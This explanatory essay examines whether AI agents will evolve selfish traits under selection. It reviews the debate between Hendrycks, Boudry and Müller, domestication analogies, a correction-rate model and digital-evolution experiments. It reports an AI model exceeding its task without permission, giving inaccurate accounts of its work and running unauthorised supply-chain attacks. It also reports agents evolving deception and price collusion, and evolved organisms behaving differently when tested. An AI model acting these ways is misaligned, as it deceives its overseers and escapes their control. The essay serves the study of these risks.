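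Müller and colleagues add that selection happens at several stages. A developer may favour docile agents, but platforms may then favour agents that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour agents that are good at attacking. Selection at these later stages can bring back a trait that the developer bred out. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but doubt that regulators can apply it without measurable thresholds. Markets, for example, are hard to classify because they have some features of each.

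### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfish AI follows from this.

Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but imperfect, and most changes are small. Other populations fit less well. Empires grow at different rates without having distinct offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without variation.

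By this measure, AI development is a marginal case. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large design changes and sometimes start from scratch. Above all, people with some foresight choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of what to keep more important, because even random variation can produce docile agents if people select for docility.

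They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that AI agents will evolve, but his argument that they will become selfish relies on what happens when nobody is choosing. In the wild, an animal that protects its own life and food usually leaves more offspring. But breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, so breeding met Lewontin's conditions and still produced the opposite of selfishness.

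Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI does qualify, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. They add that domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

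Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs. He compares an AI that hooks its users to a cigarette, a familiar kind of harm, and attributes it to the company's pursuit of profit. He is right to hold the company responsible, but his example also shows that "people are choosing" can hide a conflict between people, since the company breeds the AI for its own purposes and the user is harmed. An agent that spreads by exploiting its users is selfish in the sense used here, even if someone made a business decision to create each copy.

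Boudry and Friederich answer the argument about markets by citing two technologies that became safer under competition, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete on safety because passengers are afraid of crashes. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics expected competition to make it more dangerous. They argue that regulation, liability and customers' preferences rewarded safety in both cases.

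Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for millennia without understanding heredity, and nobody would call their selection blind even though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

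The aviation example depends on crashes being public and killing the airline's own customers. AI markets may lack these conditions. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may harm only third parties while benefiting its buyer. Competition then rewards the harm unless regulators or courts make the buyer or developer pay for it.

### Cattle, chess computers and many breeders

Müller and colleagues answer that farm animals are a poor guide to AI. Breeders selected cattle for milk and meat, and producing more of these does not help cattle escape human control. A figure from their paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduces, contrasts such traits with the cognitive ability developers want from AI. As AI gains that ability, it closes what the paper calls "the very gap that enables human control".

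Boudry replies with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass the best grandmasters but have not become any harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess suits Boudry's argument because a chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot use its skill on anything that keeps it under control. AI agents write software, administer computers and persuade people, all of which could help them escape. In Palisade's replication tests, newer Claude models improved mainly because they were better at ordinary systems administration. Chess does show that ability can grow without a motive to escape, but a person can supply that motive in one sentence of a prompt.

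The contrast with farming is also less sharp than Müller and colleagues suggest, because breeders did select traits that affected control, such as tameness. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, gives another example. Wild grasses scatter their seeds, but farmers selected grain that holds its seeds until harvest and so depends on people to sow it. This helps Boudry's case because it shows that selection can make a population easier to control. But farmers got that control by selecting for it, and AI developers would have to do the same, and keep doing it while they also select for ability.

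Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that most breeding has worked this way. Thousands of farmers, often without a plan, produced medieval crop varieties, and dog breeds diverged because owners wanted different things. He therefore expects many selectors to make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

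This works only to the extent that the selectors want different things. Hobbyists may want many different personalities, but nearly everyone who employs an agent wants it to finish the job. If agents that push past restrictions finish more jobs, thousands of independent selectors could all favour them.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July 2026, which Boudry then answered in *What Does AI Want?*. The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

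Müller and colleagues argue that testers see only behaviour. Boudry concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk", but says the same was true of all breeding until recently.

The comparison with dog breeding leaves out scale. A breeder who misjudged a dog had one bad dog or, at worst, one bad litter. But suppose an AI model fails catastrophically in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times.

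Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people that the systems could use to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. They have learned from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, deception helps the deceiver reproduce, as when false eyes on a moth's wings help it survive and leave more young, but Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed model.

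Boudry and Friederich also pointed out earlier that a model which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. This is a good objection to deception as the origin of selfish AI, but Boudry goes too far in denying any feedback. If a model reports that it finished work it never did, and its developer believes it and releases it, the false report has helped it spread. Developers also retrain models they catch doing this, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

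Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade replication tests as evidence that the threat is close. They accept that the abilities shown in these tests did not evolve, but argue that they allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that AI has lived under "total domestication" for its entire history.

Neither argument settles the timing. Most of Palisade's models failed more often than they succeeded, even against easy targets. Boudry cites a long record of domestication, but agents able to copy themselves have existed for only about two years of it. Boudry and Friederich's test for whether AI has gone feral is whether people control its reproduction. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI has already gone feral. The agents did escape, but escaping without reproducing does not meet that test.

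Müller and colleagues asked in April whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, and AI has no such history. They replied that he had misread them. They meant that the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease were known before the pandemic and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes in advance, and he expects the routes to feral AI to be equally hard to predict. If he is right, regulation that depends on predicting those routes may fail.

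Müller and colleagues invoke the 1992 Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues argue that policy must address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for deaths from the fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched Golden Rice could have prevented. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, has proposed.

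Müller and colleagues ask for more than the Rio Declaration supports. The declaration refers to *cost-effective* measures, which requires weighing costs against benefits, whereas planning for the worst outcome could justify almost any cost. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would meet both standards, and Boudry already supports one. The disagreement matters more for burdensome measures, such as restrictions on publishing model weights.

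Boudry is unpersuaded by the intuition that Müller and colleagues share with Hendrycks. He answers that judging whether machines will have goals takes knowledge of biology and psychology as well as machine learning. That is a reasonable point about AI researchers in general, but two of the three people he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

### How domesticated species go feral

A feral population lives freely and descends mainly from domesticated ancestors. Gering and colleagues describe several ways a feral population can start. Animals or plants may escape into a place where they can survive and reproduce. People may also release them deliberately, as they did with pigs on the Galápagos Islands about a century ago to keep a reserve of meat. Domesticated organisms may also cross with wild relatives or other domesticated varieties. Of 23 crop plants that became weeds or invaders,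 roughly half descended from a single domesticated line and half from crosses.

The review lists eleven domesticated mammals and five domesticated birds that have gone feral, including dogs, pigs, horses and rabbits. Researchers have also found genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants in wild populations. These figures show that domestication doesn't reliably prevent a return to the wild, at least over centuries and after many escapes. They can't be used to estimate the chance that any one escape will succeed, because they leave out the escapees that died out.

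Feral populations do not fully revert to their wild ancestors. Most feral mammals keep the smaller brains of domestic animals, though dingoes, which have lived wild for at least 3,000 years, have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size. Behaviour seems to change more readily. Feral roosters are warier of predators and more aggressive towards each other than farm birds. Weedy rice in the United States scatters its seeds again, as wild rice does, but the genetic changes responsible are not in the part of the genome that farmers' selection had altered.

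Gering and colleagues also suspect that genes farmers favoured for fast growth and large litters often help in the wild, particularly while a feral population is getting established. If so, breeders can improve a population's chances of surviving after escape without selecting for escape. This effect is a better precedent than the docile dairy cow for Müller and colleagues' concern about cognitive ability.

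A commenter on Boudry's essay was more hopeful, arguing that feral dogs still wag their tails, so AI that people had selected for docility might stay fairly docile after an escape. It might for a while, but the rice suggests that docility would last only until it interfered with reproduction, and that regaining the original trait by a different route may be enough to undo what breeders did.

Feral AI would also face problems that a feral pig does not. A pig inherits a complete reproductive system from its wild ancestors and can find food without a farmer. AI has no wild ancestors, and it needs electricity and working computers, which people supply, so a feral agent would have to live on human equipment. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues count self-maintenance as a threshold that AI has not crossed.

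### How much correction is enough

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments but no model, though biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people will, at least at first, copy the AIs that please them, and that few people look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to reflect that people can set terms for AI agents, much as an employer does for staff, so that an agent does well only if it serves its user. If agents shirk altogether, he argued, people will stop investing in them.

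The Price equation is not an answer to Cowen, because it does not specify where its numbers come from, as a model must. The earlier example of weak and strict rules can be made into a very small model.

Weak-ruled agents again leave 1.2 copies each and strict ones 1.0. In every generation, developers find and correct a fraction $r$ of the copies that would have had weak rules. If weak-ruled agents start as a share $p$ of the population, their share in the next generation is:

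$$p' = \frac{1.2\,p\,(1-r)}{1+0.2\,p}$$

The top of the fraction counts the weak-ruled copies that escape correction, and the bottom counts all copies. The share stops changing when $p' = p$, which gives $p = 1 - 6r$.

| Weak-ruled copies corrected in each generation | Share with weak rules in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% |
| 1 in 12 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% |
| 1 in 8 | 25% |
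| 1 in 6 or more | 0% |

At one in twelve, the share stays at 50% if it starts there and moves towards 50% from any other starting point. A 10% minority would take about 30 generations to reach 40%, so developers who watched only the first few generations might think they had the problem under control.

The trait dies out if more than one in six copies of weak-ruled agents are corrected. When these agents are rare, each one leaves 1.2 copies, and correcting a sixth of those leaves 1.0, the same as a strict agent. If one in four copies is corrected, the weak-ruled share falls from 50% to about 11% in ten generations and 3% in twenty.

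The share of weak-ruled agents that developers must correct depends on how large an advantage weak rules bring. If weak-ruled agents leave $1+s$ copies for every one that strict agents leave, developers must correct more than $s/(1+s)$ of the weak-ruled agents. This threshold is about one in 21 for a 5% advantage, and one in two if weak-ruled agents leave twice as many copies as strict ones.

Cowen's points fit into this model. If customers dislike ruthless agents, or if contracts take away what agents gain by misconduct, $s$ shrinks and may become negative, in which case weak rules disappear without any correction. Hendrycks expects $s$ to be positive because agents with fewer restrictions have more options. Cowen's complaint still holds, because nobody has measured $s$ or $r$ for real agents.

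Correcting one copy in six is harder than it may sound, because developers must reach the copy, notice the problem and make a repair that works. Suppose they can reach half of the weak-ruled copies, their tests catch half of those, and 80% of the repairs work. They then correct 20% of the weak-ruled copies, and weak rules die out. If open-weight copying reduces the share they can reach to one in five, they correct only 8%, and weak-ruled copies settle at 52% of the population.

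Several things could lower the correction rate in practice. A developer cannot recall weights it has published. Tests miss rare failures, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Repairs can also fail. Müller and colleagues claim that hidden triggers for bad behaviour persist under ordinary safety measures, although Boudry notes that they give no reference for this. A developer may also leave a fault in place if repairing it would delay a release or make the agent less useful.

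Correction can become less effective as the agents adapt to it. Suppose developers catch and correct one in five ordinary weak-ruled copies, but only one in ten of a variant whose weak rules are harder to detect. The ordinary kind dies out, and the variant settles at 40% of the population. Antibiotic resistance spreads in a similar way. The example assumes that copies inherit the concealment and that it has no drawbacks. If it made agents slower or less useful, fewer would have it.

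### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI publicly selected against one of its own models when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as the *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that major developers rarely shelve a model on such grounds.

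In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

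As Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder, the developer looked for unwanted traits, found them, and accepted a commercial cost to stop them from spreading. The case shows that behavioural testing can work, at least for faults common enough to appear in tests.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. Selection for the persistence customers want also produced the faults. Müller and colleagues warned of this kind of conflict between usefulness and control in their reply.

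Before OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated computer networks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra took an action even after its reasoning had identified the action as out of bounds.

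These results fit poorly with Boudry's claim that competition is making models better aligned. He cites Will Rinehart's finding that scores on alignment tests have risen over successive releases. Both trends may be real, since the alignment tests and the institute's simulations measure different things. The institute ran the simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. Even so, the unwanted behaviour in the simulations became more common across three models while OpenAI completely controlled their reproduction.

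A model's line can continue after the model is shelved. Mint reports that OpenAI is working on safety and alignment before it releases Astra or future models, so a later model may inherit much of what went into the shelved one. If the repair works, that would be correction in the sense of the example above. But a competitor that accepted a little more overreach in return for persistence could still sell the kind of agent that OpenAI held back.

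## Which traits spread: selfishness, deception and cooperation

The third premise of the evolutionary argument is that weak rules and other selfish traits usually help an agent leave more copies. Hendrycks defends it by listing traits that would help an agent spread.

An agent with weak rules has options that a law-abiding rival lacks. Suppose a chance to profit from a crime comes up in one task out of 50 and is worth as much as ten ordinary tasks. Over 50 tasks, the unscrupulous agent earns 18% more than its rival, and someone who watched 20 of its tasks would have a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the law-abiding agent would come out ahead if one crime in ten were discovered and cost the unscrupulous agent 100 tasks' worth of business.

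Seeming useful can also help an AI spread, in training as well as in the market, because trainers reward answers they believe are true. When an AI has more information than the person judging it, a false answer that matches the person's mistake can be rewarded more than a correct one. Being hard to switch off also helps. An agent that acquires money, access and influence can do more for its user, who then has more reason to keep it.

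These traits can evolve in agents that don't want anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no plan, but it infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar risk for machines that breed. Robots evolved for some task might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber, because selection acts only on how well they do the task.

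Hendrycks uses "selfish" so broadly that it covers an AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. The same definition would cover the power loom. With a definition this broad, the premise that selfish agents spread is close to a truism, since nearly anything that spreads in a crowded market does so at somebody's expense. It would be more useful to test the narrower claim that agents that harm the people they work for, or bystanders, leave more copies than otherwise similar agents that don't.

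Hendrycks's definition of selfishness concerns the spread of information, so an agent that deletes itself to make room for two copies counts as selfish. So does a population of agents that are generous to each other and indifferent to people. Cooperation is common in nature (vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed), and Hendrycks doesn't deny that it could evolve among AIs, but he doubts that it would extend to people.

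### Kin selection

Animals often help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for such help will spread:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and $r$ is the relatedness between them.

Suppose an agent gives away computing time that it could have used to make two copies of itself, and the recipient uses the time to make three. If the recipient is an identical copy, their relatedness, $r$, is 1. The benefit counts in full, and because 3 is more than 2, the tendency to help spreads. Between full siblings $r$ is one half, so the same benefit counts for only 1.5 and the tendency dies out. Between an AI and a human $r$ is zero, so the benefit counts for nothing, however large it is.

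Hendrycks reverses this inequality, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion about humans still holds despite the error.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a comparison with the rest of the population. If $\bar p$ is the share of all agents that have the helping trait, and $p_R$ is the share among those that receive help, then:

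$$r = \frac{p_R - \bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

Suppose 10% of agents are helpers. If they help whoever is nearby, and 10% of the recipients are also helpers, $r$ is zero. If 55% of the recipients are helpers, $r$ is one half, as with siblings. If helpers help only their own copies, $r$ is 1. In a network of identical copies, selection could not make the trait more or less common, because every agent would already have it. Kin selection among AIs matters where copies of rival models compete for the same hardware.

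Software agents should be good at recognising their relatives. An agent can compare its files with another agent's to see whether they match, which is a better test than any animal has for recognising a cousin. In *Selective Pressures for Accurate Altruism Targeting* (2011), Jeff Clune and colleagues studied the value of accurate recognition using Avida, a virtual world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Some programs helped close relatives, some helped programs with similar code, and some helped only programs that carried the gene for helping. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available.

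Training language models on human writing does not make them our kin in the sense relevant to Hamilton's rule. Relatedness under the rule depends on whether the recipient of help carries copies of whatever makes the agent helpful, such as a line in its prompt or a pattern in its weights, and a person carries neither. Kin selection therefore gives humans no protection, and it could make things worse by leading AIs to favour each other. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

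### Reciprocity and usefulness

Unrelated animals may cooperate if they expect to meet again. In a simple model, an agent that pays a cost $c$ to help a partner, and gets help worth $b$ in return for as long as it keeps its side of the bargain, does best to go on helping if

$$wb > c$$

where $w$ is the chance of another meeting. If a favour costs one unit of computing and brings back four, cooperation pays as long as the chance of another meeting is above 25%. If the favour brings back only 1.05 units, the chance has to be above 95%, and if it brings back less than one, cooperation never pays.

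Hendrycks expects AIs to have less reason to cooperate with humans as they become more capable. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them, and he thinks AIs far more capable than we are would likewise gain little from us. Indirect reciprocity, in which individuals earn a good reputation by helping others, has the same weakness. An agent that deals mostly with other agents needs a good reputation among them, and they may not care how it treats people.

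But at present people own the chips, pay for the electricity, hold the bank accounts and decide which agents to run. An agent can't do without these things, however slow and forgetful the people who provide them may be. So $b$ is large, and being useful to humans is a fitness advantage. Cowen's argument on Marginal Revolution that AIs will "evolve to please us" rests on this. Human Progress similarly argues that companies want friendly chatbots because customers do, and that they rush to fix one that encourages suicide or tells people to leave their spouses.

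I think this is the best reply to Hendrycks on the present situation, but it doesn't contradict his view of the future. He himself says reciprocity makes sense as long as humans can benefit AIs. The protection lasts while people control what agents need, and it weakens as agents gain control of money and machines.

Usefulness also protects people only where they can tell whether an agent has been useful. Suppose a careful agent spends 10 credits on a job and charges 15, for a profit of 5. A rival spends 2 credits on a fake that looks right, and the customer pays the same 15 unless a check exposes it. The rival earns more than the careful agent unless checks expose at least 53% of its fakes. If each exposed fake also brings a fine of 15 credits, exposing 27% is enough. Selection for pleasing people can therefore produce either honest or dishonest agents, depending on whether customers in that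 trade check the work.

Experiments with language models provide some evidence for reciprocity among agents. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, turned them into programs, and let the programs compete. They then replaced randomly chosen players with copies of more successful ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, reports that cooperative strategies came to dominate under most conditions in populations that began evenly balanced. It also raises the possibility that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective and shrink the advantage of cooperating.

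Every player in these games was a program, and cooperation between programs can be bad for people. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) cites work by Yingtao Tian in which two selling agents learned to coordinate their prices, guided by a third model that refined their strategy. This cooperation would have come at their customers' expense.

### Group selection

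Cooperators can increase as a share of the whole population even when selfish individuals reproduce faster within every group. In an invented example, one group has 80 helpers and 20 selfish agents, and another has 20 helpers and 80 selfish agents. In the first group, helpers leave 2 copies each and selfish agents leave 2.2. Agents in the second group receive less help, so helpers leave 1 copy each and selfish agents leave 1.2. The share of helpers falls in both groups, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%. But the first group grows much faster, so the share of helpers across both groups rises from 50% to 56%, or 180 of 320 agents.

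For this to continue, the groups have to stay different from one another. Otherwise selfish agents take over each group from within.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played a game. Each model decided how much to pay towards a shared target, and all of them risked a loss if the group missed it. When selection compared models only with others in the same group, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At the risk setting of 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups picked at random. In larger populations, from about seven or eight agents upwards, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which achieved the best possible result for the group when it played with copies of itself. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both cases.

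The same models playing the same game produced either a selfish or a cooperative winner, depending on which agents selection compared them with. This counts against any general claim that selection favours selfishness or that it favours cooperation.

The cooperating group may not include humans. Hendrycks argues that a group of AIs and humans will outcompete a group of AIs alone only if the humans add something. He also warns that group selection makes competition between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. But a company still needs people to own it, sign its contracts and answer for it in court, so a team of agents that dropped its humans would lose more than their labour. These advantages would disappear if the law changed or if agents found ways round it.

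### Moral reasoning

Some people expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how humans gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and AIs might use reason to extend it further. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them will act on them. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 51%.

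An AI that follows a moral theory might still harm or neglect humans. Hendrycks imagines an AI that becomes convinced of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total happiness of all sentient beings. It might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with happier AIs would do more good. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or deceive people but still not care whether their lives went well.

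A more modest alternative is to train models on ordinary human norms without waiting for them to discover any moral truth. This avoids the first assumption and much of the second, but still relies on the third. It also adds an evolutionary difficulty. If agents that follow norms against lying or stealing are copied less often, those norms will become rarer unless developers keep restoring them.

### Parasites in Tierra

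The programs in digital-organism systems such as Tierra copy themselves, mutate and die, so researchers can observe which traits selection favours rather than guess.

Tom Ray started Tierra with one program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself into free memory. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Random errors occasionally changed an instruction. Before long, a program of only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Because it was shorter, it took less time to copy.

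These parasites could not reproduce without hosts, so they declined when hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which captured the processor time of parasites that tried to use their copying code and used it to copy themselves. Some of their descendants could reproduce only by cooperating with neighbours of the same kind, and cheats that exploited this cooperation soon evolved.

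Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can arise without a designer or an intention. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the environment. Ray allowed programs to read and run code in each other's memory, and the parasites depended on this access. In Avida, each program normally runs in its own memory, so Tierra's kind of parasite can't arise unless the experimenters add a way for programs to get into each other's memory.

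### The organisms that played dead

The best-known case of evolved deception occurred in Avida. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, describes it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, but mutations that sped up replication kept interfering. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

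The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to supply random inputs like those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population itself and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

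In Avida, Ofria's rule killed every fast replicator that looked fast and left only those that looked slow, though no organism knew it was being tested. Eicher (2026) found something similar in simulations of models selected by imperfect tests. Deceptive beliefs could take over the population even when test scores had a 0.8 correlation with the models' true value. Deception fell significantly only when the simulations combined better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation in the models.

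The case bears only indirectly on AI. Blind mutation finds such tricks by trying enormous numbers of variants, while developers release models by the dozen. If one variant in a million happens to fool a test, ten million mutants will include about ten that do, but a hundred new models probably won't include any. An automated system can, however, generate and score many thousands of prompts at little expense. A language model also doesn't need random variation to start behaving differently during a test, because its training data includes text about tests.

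### Language-model agents under selection

Pilgrim and colleagues tested how selection changes populations of language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, and every answer earned 100 credits. One market fined agents 500 credits for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one credit for each token of output. Agents began with 1,000 credits. Those that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents, each using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round by rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

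The table gives averages over ten runs of each.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lines left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The market that charged for tokens rewarded short answers rather than wrong ones, but an agent that shows less working makes more mistakes. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. The change is visible in the text of the evolved prompts. One begins "You are a silent calculator", while prompts from the other market include instructions to double-check calculations.

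The agents can't have been scheming, because nobody told them about the payments and they had no memory or feedback. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense, and it does fit the narrower claim that agents that served their customers worse left more copies. But these customers paid for any answer, right or wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that poor agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work. The experiment also used a single model, and the agents never dealt with one another, so it couldn't have produced parasitism or theft.

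In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that Claude tends to make a prompt more thorough when asked to rewrite it. In the terms of the Price equation, part of the improvement in the first market may therefore be due to transmission rather than selection. An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition. Over ten generations of a game about giving, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Selection may have caused these differences, or the models may differ in how they revise a strategy.

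Deception has so far had a weaker test. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them using only their public statements. The agents then reflected on a session and rewrote their own instructions. All six models, given no guidance on whether to deceive, made false claims in a larger share of their turns after this rewriting. For GPT-5, the share rose from 64% to 78% and the win rate from 6% to 48%.

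Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Their design can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of copies. Before any revision, and without permission to deceive, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. The client couldn't check claims or punish a liar later, so the arena was the kind of market where faking should be an advantage. Even the agents that the researchers steered towards honesty made deceptive claims. Two of them made more than five distinct ones per session, which was more than agents with no steering made.

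### Deception without evolution

In several simulations that look like evolution, the agents' behavior mostly reflects what the models learned in training. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put agents in a simulated landscape where they had to gather energy. The agents reproduced without being told to, and when energy was scarce, some attacked competitors instead of carrying out their assigned tasks, according to *OpenLife* (2026). Masumori and Ikegami take the reproduction as a sign of intrinsic drives. Boudry's simpler explanation of apparent deception, that models are acting out a kind of story found in their training data, fits here too.

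*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) supports the simpler explanation. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of agents' actions when the agents could die, even under moderate pressure. There were no attacks when every agent survived but had to attract a mate to reproduce, so a change of setting was enough to stop the aggression without generations of selection. The agents had no behavioural instructions or further training, and the paper attributes their behaviour to what the model had already learned, which it calls "genetic memory".

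Training can produce harmful traits too. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. Such competition is not natural selection among agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats adjusting one model's weights during training as corresponding to the development of an individual, and evolution as acting on whole models and their descendants.

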